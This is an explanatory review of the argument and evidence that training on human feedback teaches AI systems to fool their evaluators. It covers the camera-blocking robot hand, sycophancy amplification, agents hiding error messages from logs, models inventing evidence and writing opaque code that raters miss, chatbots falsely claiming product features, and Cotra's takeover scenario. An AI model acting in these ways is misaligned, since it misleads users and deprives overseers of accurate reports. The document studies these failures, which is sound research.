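# Feedback-trained AI learning to fool its human evaluators: the argument and evidence

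## How human ratings train an AI system, and the robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. It suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognise but hard to define. For example, most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, though few could write a formula for helpfulness. By 2023 RLHF had become the main way of turning a raw language model into a chatbot such as GPT-4 or Claude, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses.

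What people approve is not always correct or good, and training of this kind pays the same reward for seeming right as for being right. Critics conclude that RLHF teaches systems to exploit the mistakes of the people who judge them. That thesis contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Evaluators err systematically. An evaluator is anyone whose judgement feeds the training, whether a hired rater or a user who rates answers while using the product. Systematic errors lean in one direction, so collecting more judgements does not cancel them.
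2. Training amplifies those errors. The system comes out of training with more of the faults that evaluators overlook than it had going in.
3. More capable systems will exploit the errors dangerously. This is a forecast, which the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made in point 20 of a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster.

Someone can accept that evaluators err systematically and still doubt that training makes matters worse, or that anything dangerous follows.

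### The training loop

The modern form of the method comes from a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games. The system under training, which researchers call the policy, is a rule for choosing actions, and at the start it acts at random. From there the procedure runs in a loop:

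1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the software cuts pairs of clips from its behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person watches both clips and marks the better one. The person can also mark a tie, or give up on the comparison, in which case the software discards it.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The policy practises by trial and error to raise its score from the reward model.

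The person then judges new clips from the improved policy. To save effort, the software prioritizes pairs for which several versions of the reward model give conflicting predictions.

The third step rests on a simple formula. The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip and adds the numbers up. If clip A totals R_A and clip B totals R_B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

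P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Equal totals give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its numbers to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance, on any comparison, that the person answers at random. This accounts for lapses of attention but not for a mistake that most people make in the same direction, because such a mistake looks the same as a preference in the data.

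The method worked well for conveying a goal with little human effort. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. Meanwhile, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip formula by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip. On eight standard robotics tasks, training the policy on 700 comparisons from hired contractors worked nearly as well as training it on the true reward.

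### The hand between the camera and the object

The same post describes an often-retold failure. The policy was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place the robot's hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be holding it. The evaluators saw a flat picture from one viewpoint and could not judge depth. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easy to estimate.

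The first-hand account of the robot hand is OpenAI's post; Christiano and colleagues do not report it in their paper. Casper and colleagues retell the case but credit a 2020 work by Krakovna and others, which appeared three years after OpenAI's post. OpenAI's account is very short and gives no figures for how many training runs ended this way or how many comparisons the evaluators got wrong. It is good evidence that such a thing can happen, but not of how often it does.

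The robot hand could have learned to fool its evaluators without any plan to do so, although OpenAI's description of policies that "trick the evaluators" suggests one. Suppose that early in training the hand drifts in front of the object by accident. An evaluator mistakes this for progress and prefers the clip, the reward model raises its score for similar movements, and the policy makes more of them. A few hundred rounds of this would produce the apparent grasp, without any representation of the evaluator or of what the evaluator believes. "Fooling" here means only that a behaviour wins approval it would lose if the evaluator saw the full situation.

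### True quality, the human verdict and the score

The robot hand example illustrates the difference between three things that usually match: how good an output is, how good a person judges it to be, and what score the reward model gives it. Two other behaviours from the 2017 experiments are useful comparisons.

| Behaviour | True quality | Human verdict | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
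| Backflip | good | good | high |
| Endless rally in Pong | poor | poor | high |
| Hand in front of the object | poor | good | high |

The Pong rally appeared when Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely. Similarly, Casper and colleagues note that language models often end up writing nonsense when developers train them against a reward model with no penalty for drifting from their starting behaviour. In both cases the cause is optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the policy towards high scores and away from its starting behaviour. With enough pressure, the policy produces outputs unlike any that people have judged, and the reward model's predictions for those outputs are poor.

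Researchers use the term reward hacking for any rise in the training score without better performance of the intended task. Both the Pong rally and the robot hand are examples, but they need different remedies. Evaluators can tell that the rally is bad play, so they mark it down when they see fresh clips, and their new ratings correct the reward model. This is why Christiano and colleagues recommend gathering judgements throughout training. With the hand, evaluators would make the same mistake again if the fresh clips came from the same camera. A more accurate reward model would not help either, since it would only predict their mistaken judgements more accurately. The white lines worked because they changed what the evaluators could see.

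Somebody also had to notice the problem first, which is easy in a simulator because the software records where the object is. But checking a chatbot's answer to a difficult medical or legal question may take an expert several hours.

### Why evaluators err in predictable ways

Evaluators work quickly. The contractors in the 2017 experiments read one or two sentences about a task, then averaged three to five seconds per comparison. Casper and colleagues add that employers often pay per item, which encourages evaluators to cut corners. Evaluators also see only part of what matters. The standard robotics tasks include a penalty for using the motors too forcefully, but Christiano and colleagues removed it because a person watching a clip cannot see motor force. That was sensible for their experiment, but in general a reward model trained on human ratings cannot learn about a quality that evaluators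 cannot see.

Casper and colleagues think better practice could reduce the problems of haste and partial views. They class tasks too hard for the evaluator and misleading outputs as fundamental limits of RLHF, which more time would not remove. They cite an experiment by Saunders and others (2022) in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

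Evaluators who cannot easily check an output's content tend to judge it by its presentation. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much confident wording sways them. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some outputs authoritative and others hesitant. Crowdworkers, who were explicitly advised to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked each output for factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate.

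When no tone was specified, crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of outputs and the authors found them in 20.3%. The figures were 2.2% and 24.6% for authoritative outputs, and 7.1% and 12.5% for hesitant ones. A confident tone therefore roughly halved the error rate that crowdworkers reported, while the authors' own rate rose slightly. The authors concede that their checks are not strictly unbiased, but bias is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Pay may explain some of it. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs against seven kinds of error, and the reported median of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

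In the same study, people also gave higher overall scores to longer responses, up to the point where the text began to repeat itself. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more useful material. The higher score is a mistake when the extra words add nothing. Raters may also err by favouring answers that agree with them, which bears on sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

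All this supports the claim that evaluators err systematically. Hosking and colleagues also found evidence, which they call preliminary, that training amplifies the errors. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from the company Cohere whose outputs people rated equally good. However, the two models differed in many ways besides RLHF.

### How firmly raters hold their judgements

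Other research tests whether raters have stable judgements. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty online participants each picked the better chatbot response in 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why they had picked it. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none.

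In about a third of the swaps, the written explanation fitted the response that the person had originally picked, so some memory of the choice survived. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the content of the substituted text. Ordinary rating work also differs from the experiment, because raters seldom have to justify their choices and often keep both responses in view. Most importantly, failing to notice a swap does not show that people prefer wrong answers. Wu found that people keep poor track of their own judgements, which by itself adds noise to the training data but does not bias it in a particular direction.

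Simpler retests also show that raters are often inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for pairs of near-duplicate items that the same rater had scored on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in one dataset and 35.7% in the other. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

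This kind of noise may matter to the thesis because there are two reasons to doubt that it fully averages out. First, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters in one dataset judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so inconsistent raters also tended to be more permissive. Second, Wu trained reward models on data in which a growing share of the human choices had been flipped at random. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the choices intact to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped, so random error in the ratings partly became a preference for length in the reward model.

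### Human ratings among other training signals

Human ratings are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two newer ones alongside RLHF. One uses tasks in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer against a known solution. The other uses rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. An AI judge grades each response against the criteria, and the grades add up to a score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes checkable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes a machine can verify, and preference-based reward models as applicable almost anywhere but opaque. Rubrics extend to open-ended work, but the evaluator is then an AI judge, whose errors create the same gap between a response's score and its quality.

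Developers mix these signals. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and says that crowd workers still help improve its models through "preference selection". Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluating finished models. Most of these areas have no answer key, so evaluators' mistakes are hardest to catch there.

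## The theoretical argument that training rewards exploiting evaluators' errors

Yudkowsky's argument in point 20 of the "List of Lethalities" (2022) takes only a paragraph. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, keeps a copy of the list on its website. The argument has two steps:

1. Raters make errors that are regular enough to predict. The model that best predicts their ratings therefore predicts their errors too, and it gives higher scores to outputs that cause those errors.
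2. If a system could "perfectly learn and perfectly maximize" whatever earns high ratings, the raters would die.

Developers fit a reward model to predict people's actual choices, so a model that did not learn a mistake raters share would predict those choices less well. Checking whether raters agree does not reliably catch shared mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias.

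The claim about death is conditional, and Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt that the condition will hold. In point 16 of the same list, he denies that training hard on an exact objective produces a system that pursues that objective. Point 20 is better read as a criticism of high ratings as a target, since even a developer who trained a system to pursue them exactly would get a disaster. As point 18 explains, one way to get high ratings is to deceive, corrupt or replace the people who give them. Only a very capable system could do that on a lethal scale, so the claim about death needs assumptions about capability that the claim about prediction does not. Point 20 also does not cover real training, in which systems learn imperfectly and optimization pressure is limited.

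### When training amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what limited pressure does. They treat training as a trade-off between a higher average reward and a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The best compromise has a simple form. For every response y to a given prompt,

new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) / Z.

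Here r(y) is the reward model's score for the response, β is the optimization pressure, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, it follows that

new frequency − starting frequency = Cov(behaviour, exp(β × r)) / Z.

The covariance is positive exactly when the starting policy's responses that show the behaviour have a higher average exponentiated reward, exp(β × r), than its other responses. Training therefore makes the behaviour more common in exactly those cases.

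For example, suppose a user believes something false and every response either agrees with the user or corrects them. All agreeing responses share one reward, all correcting responses share another, and raters prefer agreement 60 to 40. By the formula that links rewards to choices, the reward for agreeing is higher by ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β.

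| Starting share of agreement | After training at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

At β = 1, a policy that started at 50% ends up agreeing as often as raters prefer agreement. Greater pressure makes it agree more often than that, so a mild preference among raters becomes near-constant agreement. The result also depends heavily on how often the policy agreed at the start. Pressure that raises one policy from 50% to 88% raises another from 1% to only about 7%. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification almost disappears when the starting policy is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. The right value of β for a commercial chatbot depends on the developer's drift penalty and the scale of the rewards, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast for any product.

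When rewards vary within each group of responses, as they usually do, training may not amplify agreement even if a majority of comparisons favor it. Suppose evaluators prefer agreement to nine of ten equally likely corrections by 60 to 40, but prefer the tenth, an unusually clear one, to agreement by 99 to 1. The average reward for agreement is then about 0.09 lower than for corrections, and mild training makes agreement rarer. Conversely, under strong training pressure, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh a general preference for correction.

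Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it feels more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, as chatbot users do. They also point out that data from both sides of a debate would not remove the bias if raters favour whichever side the user takes.

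To measure how often rewards favour agreement in practice, the team took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to endorse the user's error and 64 under instructions to correct it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Training would push towards error on those prompts, but the correcting responses scored higher on most prompts, so it is too sweeping to say that human feedback rewards sycophancy.

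The team then tested optimization with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. Consistent with the theory, raising N increased sycophancy on prompts whose rewards favored agreement and reduced it on prompts whose rewards favored the opposite. However, the researchers used reward-model scores both to sort the prompts and to select the responses, so the result is weak evidence about human raters. Best-of-N selection also leaves the model unchanged. A more direct comparison suggests that RLHF amplifies sycophancy: across the full set of prompts, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the corresponding model without it.

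### What evaluators cannot see

A rater can read the whole of a sycophantic answer, but can't see much of what AI agents do when they run commands and use other software. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the behaviour by how good it probably was. With such an evaluator, standard RLHF rewards a policy for how good its behaviour looks, as it did with the simulated hand.

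Lang and colleagues define two faults that can result, both relative to the truly best policy. In their example, an agent installs software for a user while the evaluator reads only the log.

- **Deceptive inflation** makes the evaluator overestimate the results by more, and so makes the behaviour look better. The agent redirects error messages so that they never reach the log. A failed installation then leaves no trace, and a trusting evaluator rates the silence above a visible error.
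- **Overjustification** makes the evaluator underestimate the results by less, but at a cost to the results. The agent switches on long, detailed logging to show that the installation worked, although the user would prefer a short log.

Like "fooling", the word "deceptive" here implies nothing about intent. Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not best-looking, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of the two faults. How good a policy looks, minus how good it is, equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the best-looking policy than for the truly best one, because the best-looking policy looks better but performs worse. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher, or its average underestimate lower.

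The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and complete optimization, so it shows the direction of the incentive but not how strong it is in practice. An evaluator who is suspicious enough of a silent log removes the incentive to hide errors, but too much suspicion creates an incentive for needless logging. One possible remedy is to account for the evaluator's limited view in training. This led to the truly best policy in three of four toy cases, though the researchers attributed one success to luck. The remedy also requires developers to know what evaluators believe about the things they cannot see.

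### Errors that belong to the reward model

In both of these analyses, the reward model copies human judgement accurately, but the judgement itself contains errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied errors in the reward model's copy of that judgement. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimized policies against the smaller models.

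As optimization continued, the true reward rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, it closely followed the curve d(a − bd), where d measures drift from the starting policy and a and b are constants. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

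This curve is not evidence that policies learn to fool people, because no human rated the outputs and the judge that stood in for humans came to score them lower, much as a person would have marked down the endless Pong rally. Gao and colleagues also found that policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model to about the same degree. This is slight evidence against the assumption that bigger systems exploit errors more, although both models are small by current standards.

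### Why greater capability might make the problem worse

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper that introduced modern RLHF, gave an early version of the worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well on goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter or reducing reported crime, but badly on goals such as helping the voter work out what is true or actually preventing crime. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. People would notice at first and improve their measures, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for them to correct. He adds that a system which sought influence for its own ends would also do well in training, since good performance is a way to gain influence. He did not know how often training would produce such systems.

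*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more precise version of the problem. It describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the AI must represent the tampering in some form.

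An obvious remedy is to train a second component, which the authors call the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would supply the correct answers for simple cases that they fully understand. Two very different reporters could pass this training:

- The **direct translator** converts the prediction model's information about the vault into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would answer after watching the footage.

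The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. In harder cases, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe if the footage would convince a person. Suppose people get 10 of 1,000 training answers wrong. The human simulator matches all 1,000 and the direct translator matches 990, so training favours the simulator. Yudkowsky's argument about predicting ratings uses the same reasoning. Even with perfect labels, the two would tie, and the training data would give no reason to prefer the honest direct translator. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case. They do not claim that training would find the human simulator, and they found it plausible that simple training would produce the direct translator.

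Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) argues that a system that understands how its developers train it would end up "playing the training game" by making its behaviour look as desirable as possible and knowingly disregarding its developers' intentions wherever these conflict with reward. A strategy of lying whenever lies earn more reward does as well as an honest strategy where evaluators judge correctly, and better where they are wrong. More careful raters and extra safety tests would change which lies earn more reward, but honesty would earn as much overall only if they eliminated every such case.

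Cotra accepts that flattery and white lies during training would not be catastrophic, but sees danger after deployment, when many copies of the system have real power and may get more reward by seizing control of it than by pleasing people. This scenario assumes that companies race to build the most powerful systems they can, that training on human feedback is enough to produce them, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra did not believe the assumptions about racing and precautions but adopted them to make the discussion clearer.

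### Reward without a reward-seeking goal

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in the essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led to that action. Those computations concern rubbish and bins, so the robot need not come to value the reward itself. Even if training selects for high reward, the system may not pursue it, just as people do not generally pursue genetic fitness even though evolution selected for it. Yudkowsky uses the same example in point 16.

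If Turner is right, the AI in Cotra's scenario loses its simplest motive for a takeover, and Yudkowsky's perfect maximizer becomes less likely. The mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe would still work, because training can reinforce flattery, just as it can reinforce picking up rubbish, without the system having any goal.

The writer Gwern also disputed Turner's argument, replying to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner has since withdrawn one supporting argument, that a system could not learn to seek reward early in training because it would not yet have the concept. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, Turner rates reward-seeking as more likely than in 2022 but still predicts that ordinary training will not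 produce it spontaneously. The essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This result is reassuring about reward tampering, but the experiment did not test whether a model learns to mislead the people who rate it.

### Judging and producing

Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, has argued that judging work is usually easier than producing it. Checking a finished Sudoku, for instance, takes much less time than solving it. If the same is true of most tasks, people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, especially with help such as debate between AIs or AI-written critiques.

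Points 28 to 30 of Yudkowsky's list work as a reply. A system smarter than its evaluators will find options they would not consider, and the effects of its actions depend on a world that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky concludes that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. This conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since software can check a mathematical proof that no person could have found. It is more convincing for plans whose effects depend on how markets, governments or living things respond.

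Even if judging answers is easier than producing them, training can still make undetected errors more common. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, evaluators catch nine in ten of the wrong ones, and undetected errors earn the same high reward as right answers. The formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that very strong optimization pressure would remove the detected errors and leave a policy that is right about 91% of the time, up from 50%. But undetected errors would grow from 5% of all answers to 9%, and the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct) would rise from 10% to 100%. So Leike could be right that human judgement is good enough to train a much better system, and critics could also be right that the remaining errors would be the ones people miss.

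### The case for benign generalization

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who expect trained systems to generalize well, put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a 2023 reply by the researcher Steven Byrnes. One argument for such optimism is that honesty may be a simpler or more natural strategy than deception, so training could settle on it even when deception would be rewarded slightly more. A related reason for hope, from Christiano's 2019 essay, is that training modifies successful policies gradually, so a policy might be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

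Cotra thinks it is dangerous to rely on this, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a system that transforms science but too weak to find a strategy that predictably earns more reward than honesty. Christiano also qualifies the hopeful argument. Once a system is sophisticated enough, he argues, seeking slightly more influence could improve its score as much as understanding its task slightly better.

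Cotra's reply is most persuasive if training rewards deception often and by a wide margin. The starting policy matters more if evaluators are only occasionally wrong or only slightly prefer the wrong answer. For example, if raters prefer a falsehood 60 to 40, a policy that starts out telling it 1% of the time would tell it only about 7% of the time after training at β = 5.

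## Experiments that check evaluators against known answers

To find out whether training makes undetected errors more common, researchers need tasks with known answers, so that they can compare human verdicts with the truth before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers looked for what they call unintended sophistry, in which a model becomes more convincing when it is wrong, although its developers did not intend this. They tested whether the model's outputs fooled people, and not only the reward model.

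### Reading questions and computer programs

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Several people had established the correct answers without a time limit. The policy had to choose an option and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

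Both starting policies were small open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The team fine-tuned them on examples of each task, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

- **General reading reward:** a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers to their own prompts.
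- **Task-specific reading reward:** a reward model trained on people's verdicts about QuALITY answers and arguments, which Khan and others had collected for a 2024 study of debate.
- **Programming reward:** 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward contained no human ratings because the team had too few of them to train a reward model, and a pilot study had shown that evaluators typically check a program with two or three simple tests of their own. The substitute reward was a good proxy for evaluators' verdicts. Its correlation with them was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

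Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

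| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot be due to the policy failing different questions after training.

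The other two columns show where the extra approval came from. Accepting more outputs of either kind raises approval, but the error rate rises if those outputs are wrong and falls if they are right. If correctness stayed the same, the increase in wrongly approved outputs is therefore half the sum of the rises in approval and error rate. By this calculation, wrong outputs account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval with the general reading reward, and practically all of the 14.3-point rise for programming. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 5.

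Carelessness is unlikely to explain the rise in evaluators' errors. Evaluators on the reading task used their full three minutes for answers from both before and after RLHF. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every setting, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

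### How the outputs misled people

The reading policy invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. The earlier ones were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one example from after training, the policy defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained policy also argued more consistently. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error.

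The trained programming policy wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to recognise as wrong. The trained policy also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

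As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem. On the reading task, however, part of the difference arose because the control reward ignored the quality of the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

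The team also tried an existing method that uses a model's internal activity to detect bad outputs. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models in this experiment.

### A re-examination of the reading results

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (listed for ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found two serious problems with the reading task. First, the reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument but not the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. Second, the policy received only the first 482 tokens of the story. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that this excerpt did not contain enough information to settle the question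 in about 86 to 88% of cases.

A policy in that position can learn to argue well but can hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the policy ended up choosing the same answer letter for about 98% of questions.

They then ran a corrected version in which both the policy and the reward model received the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering and the reward model could see which quotations were genuine. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the reward hacking disappeared. In a further run, they cut the story again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text alone therefore cannot explain the original result, which also depended on the older model, the prompts,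 or both.

That last run offers limited reassurance, because Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking only when accuracy fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues had reported higher approval with flat correctness, which would not count as reward hacking under this criterion. Chandna and colleagues also re-ran only one of the three settings and had no people judge the outputs, so they did not test whether the corrected policy's remaining errors were more convincing than before.

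Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because hurried human judges cannot check a long article either, so a reward model that isn't given the story imitates realistic supervision. They added that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that they had never rewarded the policy for deceiving anyone or prompted it to do so. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper did not mention these choices, and that judges in the earlier debate research had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

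The reply is a fair defence of a reward model with limited information. It is less convincing about the policy being trained, which can still read the passage when the judge is in a hurry.

The programming result holds up better. The software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and capped program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the programming reward came from two automatic tests, not human ratings. The experiment therefore has no setting in which a policy with adequate information learned from human ratings and then fooled people. It does show that training on a crude imitation of human checking can produce errors that real people miss. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real, and say it has already affected products trained on users' ratings.

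### False claims to shoppers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence. Its title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a shopper choose among three products. The shopper wants a particular feature but can see only the prices, while the chatbot also has a table of features. The researchers varied the table's information about the cheapest product and ran 1,200 scenarios for each version. An AI judge recorded whether the chatbot claimed that the product had the feature.

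| What the chatbot's table said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Llama 2 gave similar results. To check whether the model had simply become confused, the team also put the facts to it as multiple-choice questions and treated the probabilities of its answers as its beliefs. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth:

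index = 1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims|.

The index is 0 when the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly, or reverse them perfectly as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when claims and beliefs are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29, so the change was mostly in what the model reported, not in what it could work out from the table.

The "RLHF" training in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from a larger Llama model, not from people. This model simulated a shopper, made a purchase decision and chose the more satisfying of two conversations. It rated the service before it had information about whether the product was suitable. This is a clear case of an evaluator that cannot check a claim, but real customers may be more sceptical or have other sources of information.

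The *RLHS* study tested two versions of the chatbot on 200 real people. The researchers had trained one version on immediate ratings and the other on ratings that the simulated shopper gave after learning how the purchase turned out. Participants at first rated the two about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After learning whether their purchases met the requirement, they rated the first version 2.65 and the second 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

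People approved of advice that left them worse off, and delaying the feedback largely prevented the problem, much as the white lines did for the robot hand. The human study did not include the model from before training, so it compares two kinds of feedback and does not measure how much RLHF increased deception of real people.

### Critics and weaker supervisors

Delayed feedback works only if the truth emerges before evaluators have to give their ratings. Another approach is to give evaluators an AI assistant that looks for faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and others, 2022) and in computer code (OpenAI's CriticGPT project, 2024). In both projects, the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and others included subtle,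 misleading errors in their tests, but neither project measured whether critics remain useful after training has made the model being evaluated better at winning approval.

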